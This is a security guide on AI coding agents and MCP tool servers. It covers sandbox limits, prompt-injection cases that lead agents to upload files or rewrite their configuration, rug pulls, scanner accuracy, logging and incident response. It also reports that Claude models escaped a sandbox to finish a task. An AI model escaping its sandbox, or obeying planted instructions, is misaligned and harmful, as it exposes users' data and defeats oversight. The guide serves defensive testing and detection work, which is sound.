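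A sandbox may fail to start even when the user has turned it on. According to Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide, Claude Code treats this as a fatal error only if someone has changed a setting. Anyone relying on the sandbox should make that change, especially for unattended work. Users of other agents should find out whether their agent's sandbox is on, what happens if it fails, and whether it covers tool servers as well as the shell.

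Claude Code's sandbox applies to its shell tool. Anthropic's sandbox software can also confine a tool server, but the user has to set that up. In Cowork, Anthropic moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there, broke when the virtual machine updated and sometimes needed other programs on the computer. Anthropic now treats them like any other software the user installs. A user who knows that Cowork runs in a virtual machine could easily assume that the tool servers do too.

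### What a sandbox lets through

An agent can still do anything its limits allow, including deleting the whole project. Cowork helps by letting users share a folder in a mode that permits changes but not deletion, though overwriting a file can be just as damaging. Backups that the agent can't reach are better protection.

Attackers can also misuse a permitted service. Cowork has to connect to Anthropic's own service, so its network filter allowed that domain. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in a user's workspace could get Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on the same service. The filter let the files through because their destination was allowed. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token.

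The same problem affects any permitted site where strangers can have accounts. Claude Code's cloud version allows GitHub and several other code-hosting services by default, according to Claude Almanac. Anthropic now advises treating each permitted domain as permission to use everything that service offers. Ideally, the user would permit only particular actions or accounts, but few simple filters can do this. Keeping secrets out of the sandbox is easier, and it works for every service.

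Files that the agent leaves behind, such as build scripts and version-control hooks, may later run outside the sandbox, so hosts protect some paths inside a project.

The host also generally runs outside the sandbox. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code acted on a project's files before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In the most direct case, Claude Code started up and ran a command named in the project's settings. It now waits for the user's answer before reading such settings.

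Sandboxes can have flaws. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved. It says the standard components it used have been dependable, while its custom-built filter failed. Most users are therefore better off with widely used sandbox software, kept up to date, than with software they write themselves.

### Installing a tool server means running a program

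To start a local tool server, the host reads a command from its configuration and has the operating system run it. The host doesn't check whether the new program uses the protocol until after starting it. *The MCP STDIO Remote Code Execution Flaw* (2026) traces this sequence in Codex and notes that the command's effects remain even if the server fails to start. The command may therefore have taken effect even when the host reports an error.

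Some hosts let people install a server with one click on a web page, and early versions of this feature could run the command without showing it to them. A proposal known as SEP-1024 was written to close this gap. Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, requires a host with one-click installation to do the following before it runs anything:

- Show the exact command, with all its arguments and nothing cut off.
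- Warn that running it may be dangerous.
- Wait for the user to approve it, and let her cancel.

The proposal has final status, and the Model Context Protocol security guidance contains the same requirements. Visual Studio Code and Cursor already had such dialogs when Delimarsky wrote the proposal.

Seeing the command is most useful when the user didn't mean to install anything, or when the command plainly does something unrelated to the server. It is much less useful for judging the server, because a typical command downloads a named package and runs it, and the user can't tell from that line what code the package contains. Delimarsky acknowledges that people may approve malicious commands anyway and that attackers may make them look legitimate. The requirement also covers only one-click installation, so it doesn't clearly apply when an agent edits the configuration file directly.

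The guidance requires a consent dialog ("MUST") but only recommends running the server in a sandbox ("SHOULD"), so a host can follow every binding rule and still start the server with all of the user's permissions. This is unfortunate, because a sandbox would still protect a user who had approved the wrong server. Tests by Huang and colleagues showed that sandboxing need not break the server's normal functions.

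A user can confine most servers herself. The developer could run her issue tracker's server in a container that has the tracker's key and access to one domain, but no shared folders. A file server needs the project folder but no network access. Servers that control other programs on her computer are harder to confine, and she should install those only if she would trust their publisher with her account.

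### OX Security's finding and the maintainers' reply

In April 2026, OX Security described the way hosts launch local servers as a critical flaw at the core of MCP. The official toolkits run any command they receive without checking it. If a web application lets visitors add a tool server, a visitor can enter any command and the application will run it.

OX reported the problem in many products. They differed in whether an attacker first had to log in:

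| Product | Did the attacker need a login? |
|---|---|
| Langflow | No, because anyone who could reach it could obtain a session |
| Langchain-Chatchat, Fay | No |
| GPT Researcher | No, and a malicious web page could also trigger the flaw |
| LiteLLM, LangBot | Yes |
| Bisheng | Yes, but anyone could register |
| Windsurf | Not relevant, since planted instructions changed the configuration on the user's own computer |

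OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* also lists Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot among the coding tools whose configuration an attacker could change through planted instructions. Those four asked the user to approve the edit first, and their makers didn't consider the issue a vulnerability. Windsurf made the edit without asking. OX calls the attack on Windsurf "zero-click", though in its demonstration the user had first copied a prompt from the attacker's website.

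Anthropic declined to change the protocol. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post highly critical of the company, quotes its reply as "we believe that this design does represent a secure default." The makers of two popular toolkits, LangChain and FastMCP, gave similar answers. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* now sets out the maintainers' position that a malicious local server can already run any code because the user has started it. The policy says the local connection "is not a sandbox" and leaves it to whoever runs the server to isolate it by reducing its rights.

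The maintainers are right about a person setting up a server on her own computer, because she can already run any command the toolkit would run for her. The flaw appears when an application accepts a command from someone else, and only the application's developer can know where the command came from.

OX still has a reasonable complaint about the toolkits, which didn't warn developers that passing on a visitor's input would give the visitor control of the server. Many developers made this mistake. OX suggested that toolkits accept arbitrary commands only after the developer turns on a setting. This wouldn't stop an attack by itself, but it would make the danger hard to miss. OX also suggested a list of permitted programs, which would be weaker, as its own successful attack on Flowise shows. It would be much safer to let visitors choose only from a fixed list of complete commands.

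OX estimates that up to 200,000 servers are vulnerable, and mentions more than 150 million downloads. The download count is a poor measure of risk, because most programs built with these toolkits presumably never take commands from strangers. The stronger evidence is that OX ran commands on six live platforms and that several makers released fixes. Nine of the eleven server directories OX tested accepted a malicious test entry, so a directory listing doesn't prove that anyone has checked the server.

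### Langflow's missing login

Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents, usually runs as a web application. OX reported its flaw in January 2026, when it found 915 Langflow servers on the public internet. OX says the maintainers didn't acknowledge the report directly until March.

On 28 October, IBM, which handles Langflow's security reports, published a bulletin about four more flaws. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) summarises it:

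| Flaw | Account needed | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-93680 | No | Bypass security restrictions |
| CVE-2026-110186 | No | Run code on the server |
| CVE-2026-110193 | Yes | Get Langflow's assistant to create a component that runs commands |
| CVE-2026-110192 | Yes | Obtain sensitive information |

Attackers could exploit the two most serious flaws without authenticating. IBM says an attacker could run code through the feature that lists a server's MCP tools. Langflow also enabled automatic login by default, which made every visitor a superuser. Trent (2026) writes in *MCP as the New Attack Surface* that earlier fixes had shortened the resulting sessions but still let anonymous visitors start one.

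A Langflow server in this state was nearly the same as an unauthenticated shell service. The code included a warning that automatic login was only for development, but it was on by default, and many users never read the code.

The flaws affect versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Version 1.13.0 fixes them and turns automatic login off by default. In its bulletin, IBM offers no workaround and doesn't say whether turning off automatic login protects an older version, so owners should upgrade. Until they can, they should at least take the server off the public internet. As of 30 October, neither critical flaw was in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, but six earlier Langflow flaws were.

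Requiring a login wouldn't be enough for a Langflow server with many users. Besides CVE-2026-110193, IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features* describes an earlier flaw that let a logged-in attacker run arbitrary commands. Running Langflow in a container would keep such an attacker away from the rest of the machine, though not from the keys and databases that Langflow uses.

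### OpenCode's unsafe sign-in

OpenCode is a coding agent that runs on the developer's own computer. The attack came from a remote tool server that the developer had connected to it, and the flaw did not involve a missing login. Poireault (2026) reports in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* that Pillar Security found the flaw and disclosed it on 19 October.

When a remote server requires a sign-in, it gives the host a web address to open in the user's browser. On Windows, OpenCode opened this address with a component that passed it through a shell. A malicious server could supply an address containing text that the shell would run as a command on the developer's computer without further approval. The flaw also affected Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on Windows.

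OpenCode's maker, Anomaly, replied that malicious tool servers were outside its threat model, the set of attacks it tries to prevent. This exclusion is easier to justify for a local server, which already runs code on the user's computer. A remote server normally doesn't run code there, and some people choose one for that reason. The Model Context Protocol security guidance also prohibits hosts from using a shell to open web addresses.

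A sandbox around OpenCode's shell tool probably wouldn't have stopped this attack, because OpenCode itself opened the address. Running the whole application in a container or virtual machine would have limited the damage.

Anomaly fixed the flaw on 28 September in version 1.18.33. It didn't publish a security advisory or request an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws, so vulnerability scanners won't flag older copies, and people using OpenCode on Windows have to check the version number themselves.

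## Testing a setup and detecting a compromise

A safeguard can be enabled and still fail. Claude Code may keep running when its sandbox fails to start, and until July 2025 the official file server could open files outside its allowed folders. A user can find gaps like these by trying a harmless version of the attack before connecting the agent to anything valuable.

### A safe test

A user testing her setup needs a disposable machine, such as a new virtual machine with the same operating system, host, tool servers and settings as her own. It should contain no real documents, keys or logged-in accounts.

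King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, took similar precautions when they recorded 4,047 agent sessions, many with working attacks. Each session had a new container and fake credentials. Listening programs accepted connections only from the same machine, and "stolen" data went to addresses reserved for testing. The researchers didn't rely on the containers to prevent harm, since an attack that escaped would still have had nothing real to steal.

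The test itself doesn't need a real attack. An attempt to create a marker file, an empty file with a recognisable name, in a protected place shows whether an attacker could write there. The procedure is as follows:

1. Turn every safeguard off and ask the agent to create the marker. If this fails, the test is broken, and later failures will mean nothing.
2. Turn on one safeguard and try again, leaving the others off.
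3. Repeat the attempt in new sessions, with different wording and different protected places.
4. After each attempt, look for the marker on the disk and check the record of tool calls. The agent's own account of what happened isn't enough.
5. Write down which safeguard stopped the action, then delete the marker and move on to the next safeguard.
6. Turn everything on and give the agent some ordinary work, to make sure it can still do it.

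If all the safeguards are on and no marker appears, the user knows only that something stopped the test. The model may have happened to refuse while the sandbox wasn't working, and the next request might get through.

| Safeguard | Harmless test | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| The model's refusal | A document asks for the marker, and the user asks only for a summary | The record contains no call to create the file |
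| Approval prompt | The user asks for the marker | The host asks first, and shows the full location and contents |
| Permission classifier | The same document, with approval prompts off | The record shows a proposed call and a denial |
| Folder limit | The user asks the file tool for a marker outside the allowed folder | The server returns an error |
| Sandbox, files | The user asks for the same marker through the shell tool | The operating system returns an error |
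| Sandbox, network | A command tries to contact a test server she controls | No connection arrives |

Nobody can switch off the model's ability to refuse, but a model will usually agree to create an empty file when the user asks for one. The direct requests in the table therefore let her test the later safeguards without the model refusing first.

Markers are a good test of folder limits and sandboxes, which treat an empty file and a malicious one alike. They are a weaker test of the model and the classifier, which may let a marker through because it is harmless. Adding a comment to the disposable machine's startup file is a more realistic test, and a comment doesn't run anything.

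A trial should not count if the agent never opens the planted document, because it hasn't tested any safeguard. Counting it as a successful defense makes the setup look safer than it is. King and colleagues separated sessions in which the agent never used the planted material from those in which it used the material but the attack had no effect.

### What zero failures prove

Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

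(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The result is a 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true rate were higher, at least 95% of such tests would produce a failure.

| Trials with no failure | Quick estimate, 3/n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 72 | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
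| 720 | 0.42% | 0.42% |

Ten clean trials feel convincing, but a safeguard that fails one time in five would pass such a test about 11% of the time.

The number of independent trials may also be smaller than the number of attempts. Claude Code's clean result in the Trajectory Labs evaluation gives an upper bound of 0.42% if all 720 attempts are independent, but they covered only 72 scenarios. If a safeguard that stops a scenario once will nearly always stop it again, the repeats add little information, and the bound is closer to 4%. The right figure is between these, depending on how much results vary within a scenario.

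Both bounds also assume that future attacks resemble the ones in the test, so neither limits the success rate of an attacker who keeps revising an attack until it works.

Repeating the same request matters much less for a folder limit or a sandbox, because the operating system applies the same rule every time. Fifty identical attempts show little more than two or three would. Trying different protected places and different tools is more useful. For the model and the classifier, the user should vary the requests and repeat each one.

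### What scanners find in a tool server

A scanner looks for weaknesses in a tool server before anyone uses it. Radosevich and Halloran built one called McpSafetyScanner. The user gives it the configuration file that lists her servers, and three AI agents, which ran on GPT-4o in the original study, do the work:

1. A "hacker" agent collects the servers' tools, resources and prompts, and works out how an attacker could misuse them.
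2. A "security auditor" agent searches the web, an archive of research papers and the forum Hacker News for similar weaknesses and their remedies.
3. A "supervisor" agent combines the findings into a report.

The scanner produced each report in less than a minute on a laptop, but the evidence for its accuracy is thin. Radosevich and Halloran published two reports, both about the four servers they had used in their own attacks. The scanner found the weaknesses behind those attacks, but the researchers gave no results for other servers and no count of false alarms.

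In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) later tested McpSafetyScanner and Cisco's MCP scanner against their own tool, also called VIPER-MCP. The two older scanners missed between 64% and 73% of the flaws, while VIPER-MCP missed 7.7% and raised no false alarms. It traces whether text in a tool's arguments can reach a dangerous function in the server's code, then has an agent try to trigger the flaw. It confirmed 106 previously unreported flaws in 39,884 public code repositories. The comparison may favor VIPER-MCP because the researchers built it, but the confirmed flaws are hard to dispute because an agent triggered them.

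Other tests of scanners also found high error rates:

| Scanner | What it had to find | Share found | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| McpSafetyScanner and Cisco's MCP scanner (Sun and colleagues) | Flaws in server code | 27–36% | 25–43% |
| Cisco's MCP scanner (King and colleagues) | Sessions with a tampered server | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| Cisco's skill scanner (*MaliciousSkillBench*) | Malicious skills | 6.5% | 0.4% |
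| SkillFortify (*MaliciousSkillBench*) | Malicious skills | 55.3% | 42.1% |

In King and colleagues' test, Cisco's scanner flagged harmless sessions about as often as tampered ones, so an alert gave no useful information about tampering. The last two rows come from *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of scanners for agent skills. On skills from held-out sources, SkillFortify flagged 25% of the malicious ones and 50% of the harmless ones.

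Running several scanners doesn't reliably show whether a skill is safe. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 skills for OpenClaw, a personal agent, and their results differed on 23,702. In an audited set of 276 cases, a weighted share of about 24% of those that no scanner had flagged should have been flagged.

Scanners are more accurate when the evidence is a simple pattern in the code. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports a manual check of 294 findings from its own scanner, of which 56% were correct. Accuracy was 79% to 93% for narrow patterns, such as a server installing a package without specifying an exact version, but only 17% to 24% for findings that depend on how the program later uses a value, including whether text reaches a shell. Findings of this second kind matter most for code execution, so a developer should read the code concerned before accepting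 or dismissing one.

Newer tools try to confirm what they report. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) introduces SCAN-MCP, which also looks for weaknesses that arise between tools and counts a finding as correct only if a sandbox test confirms it. AI-Infra-Guard, by Yang and colleagues at Tencent, uses a language model to read a server's code or probe a running server. It treats the code as untrusted because instructions planted there could mislead the scanner too. MCP-Guard, described in a survey by Rostamzadeh and colleagues, checks messages while the agent is working. It checks them first with patterns, then with a small trained model, and uses a language model for doubtful cases.

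### What a scan leaves out

A clean scan of a server is little evidence that the agent that will use it is safe. The RADE attacks, for example, didn't need a faulty server. Yang and colleagues point out that weaknesses in an agent's behaviour appear only when somebody interacts with the running agent, and their framework includes a separate part for testing agents through conversation.

Sun and colleagues don't count a tool as vulnerable if its purpose is to run commands. This rule makes sense when looking for programming mistakes, but a shell server could pass the scan and still run any command an attacker got the agent to send.

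A scan also covers a server only as it was at the time of the scan. *MCP Tools*, by Beretta, Carlock and Pease, describes "rug pulls", in which a publisher changes a tool's description or behaviour after the user has approved it, often without triggering a new approval. It also shows that one tool's description can change how the model uses another, even if the model never calls the first. Users should therefore scan again after every update and test all the servers together on the disposable machine.

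### What to log and what to watch

Any safeguard can fail, so the user also needs a way to detect failures. MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, *ATLAS* (2026), recommends logging an agent's intermediate steps, its use of data and tools, any installation commands, and the agent's identity. In practice, each entry should contain the time, the session, the tool and server, the complete arguments, the result, and whether a rule, a classifier or a person approved the call. Without the arguments, the log may show only that the agent edited a file.

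The log should go somewhere the agent can't write, or an attacker could edit it. It may also contain passwords and private documents, so few people should be able to read it.

A log of tool calls doesn't show everything a command does. If the agent runs a project's tests, the log contains that one command, but not the programs the tests start or the files they change, which the operating system can record. King and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent and several types of attack, including 31 real tool servers that they had altered to behave maliciously. Each kind of evidence was poor at identifying some attacks that the other revealed, and combining them generally worked best. The detectors examined finished sessions, so they would be more useful for investigating an attack than for stopping one in progress.

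Collecting system records from every session may be too much for one person, but a few alerts cover the changes that matter most:

| Alert | Common innocent cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A startup file or scheduled job changes | An installer added a line | Which program made the change, and what will now run |
| The login-key file changes | The user added a new laptop | Who owns each key |
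| A new process waits for network connections | A developer started a test website | Which program it is, and whether other machines can reach it |
| The agent's server list or settings change | An update or a new plugin | Which command each new entry starts, and whether approvals are still on |

File-integrity software can provide the alerts about files. It stores a fingerprint of each important file and reports any file that no longer matches. McpSafetyScanner's report recommended one such program, Tripwire. The user can test the alerts by adding a comment to a watched file and seeing how long the warning takes to arrive.

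*Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File*, a rule from the security monitoring vendor Elastic, covers the last row of the table on Windows and macOS. It checks every five minutes for changes to the settings of agents such as Claude, Codex and Cursor, and alerts when the program that made the change hadn't recently changed those files before. This avoids an alert for every routine edit, but if an agent often edits its own settings, a change it makes because of planted instructions may look routine. On a single laptop, where the server list rarely changes, an alert for every change is probably better.

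### Finding agents on company machines

A company first has to know which agents its employees are running. In November 2026, Canale and Soulis published a test of Agent Detector, an open-source program they wrote to find unapproved agents on Windows computers. They ran the test five times on one laptop, using 12 synthetic agents, 9 harmless workloads, and 3 pieces of AI software that weren't agents.

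Three of the harmless programs were what Canale and Soulis call behavioural twins. A twin runs the same script as an agent, with the same shell and connection pattern, but contacts an ordinary online service instead of an AI model.

| Method | Agents found | Harmless workloads flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 |
| A script interpreter with an encrypted connection and a shell | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 |
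| Any program with an encrypted connection and a shell | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 |
| Agent Detector | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 |

The two behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a routine package installation. Outside the test, the broader rule also flagged a code editor and the Windows desktop. Agent Detector avoided these mistakes by identifying which service a program connected to. It treated a program as a probable agent if it contacted an AI service and also ran a shell.

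Several details weaken the perfect score. An agent counted as found if the detector caught it in most of the five runs, and the detector caught two agents in only three. With administrator rights, the score was 11 of 12. Canale and Soulis give a 95% interval of 74% to 100% for the 12 detections. By the calculation above, no false alarms in nine workloads is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 28%. They had also corrected the program after seeing its mistakes on some of the same cases.

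Timing was the larger problem, because the test scanned each agent within seconds of its start, but the detector normally scans once an hour. When scans ran at random times, 15 of 40 found an agent that connected only occasionally. For several AI services, the detector could recognise a connection only while Windows stored the service's name, which was at most five minutes. The detector also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one that reached its model through an unknown intermediary, and one inside Windows Subsystem for Linux.

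Agent Detector can help a company list its agents, although an empty report doesn't prove that a machine has none. The tool wasn't designed to detect whether an approved agent is following an attacker's instructions.

### Why the agent's actions look like the user's

An agent normally runs under the user's account, so the system records its actions as the user's. It also does routine development work, such as editing files, installing packages and starting shells. King and colleagues found that the typical malicious session matched the typical harmless one on the system-level measurements most useful for detection, and that only the more extreme sessions stood out.

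Telling whether the user requested an agent's action is harder than telling an agent from its behavioural twin. Claude Code might add one login key because the user asked for it, and later add another because of instructions on a web page. The program, account, AI service and type of change are the same in both cases, so identifying the AI service, which separated agents from their twins in Canale and Soulis's test, doesn't help. An investigator has to compare the tool calls with the user's messages and the documents the agent read, so the log should keep all three.

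If the agent has its own user account, the system's records will separate its actions from the user's, although they still won't show whose instructions the agent was following.

ATLAS provides names for the main things an investigator might find. The last column suggests where to look:

| ATLAS technique | What the attacker does | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Discover AI Agent Configuration (T0084) | Reads the agent's settings or asks it what tools it has | Unexpected questions in the conversation log |
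| AI Agent Tool Poisoning (T0110) | Puts malicious content in a tool's description, code or results | A changed description or version |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration (T0081) | Changes the settings, tools or safeguards | New servers, or approvals switched off |
| AI Agent, for command and control (T0108) | Uses the agent to fetch and run commands | Tool calls that the user's messages don't explain |
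| Escape to Host (T0105) | Gets out of a container, or has tools run outside it | Agent commands running on the main system |
| Machine Compromise: Local AI Agent (T0112.000) | Controls the agent and gains all its access | Any of the alerts above |

According to MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, a change to an agent's configuration can outlast a single agent and affect every agent that shares the settings. MITRE (2026) also found such changes among the common techniques in its investigation of OpenClaw, along with prompt injection and the misuse of an agent's tools. The agent's configuration files are therefore worth monitoring even if the user can set up only a few alerts.

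### What to do after a compromise

If an alert has no innocent explanation, the order of the response steps matters. Deleting a suspicious file immediately may destroy the evidence of how it got there, and changing passwords doesn't help while the attacker can still read the new ones.

1. **Disconnect the machine.** Turn off Wi-Fi and unplug any network cable, then stop the agent. This cuts off an attacker who has a shell and stops further data from leaving. Leave the computer on for now, because switching it off erases the list of running processes. Don't ask the agent to investigate, since the planted instructions may still be in its conversation.
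2. **Preserve the logs.** Copy the tool calls, conversations, agent settings, startup files and system records to a separate drive. Record the running processes and open connections as well. Some hosts delete old sessions automatically.
3. **Remove the persistence.** Check startup files, scheduled jobs, login keys, allow rules, the server list, plugins and instruction files, then build scripts and version-control hooks in every project the agent could write to. In the Forever Security case, deleting the instruction file would have left the attacker's tool server in place. Remove the source too, because a poisoned document in a search database can start the attack again.
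4. **Replace the credentials.** Use a different computer. Include every password, key and login token that the compromised account could read, and sign out of all browser sessions. If the attacker may already be using a stolen key, cancel it immediately from the other computer instead of waiting for the earlier steps.
5. **Rebuild if in doubt.** Erase the disk, reinstall the operating system and restore documents from a backup made before the attack. Review any code before running it again.

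A user who finds one unwanted line in a startup file, and whose logs account for everything the agent did, may not need to rebuild the machine. If an attacker had a working shell, rebuilding is usually the better choice, because the attacker could have changed any file in the account and the tool-call log wouldn't show it. If the agent and everything it started ran in a container, the user can delete the container but still has to check the folders shared with it. The user should also warn anyone who received code from the machine since the attack, because they may have run it.
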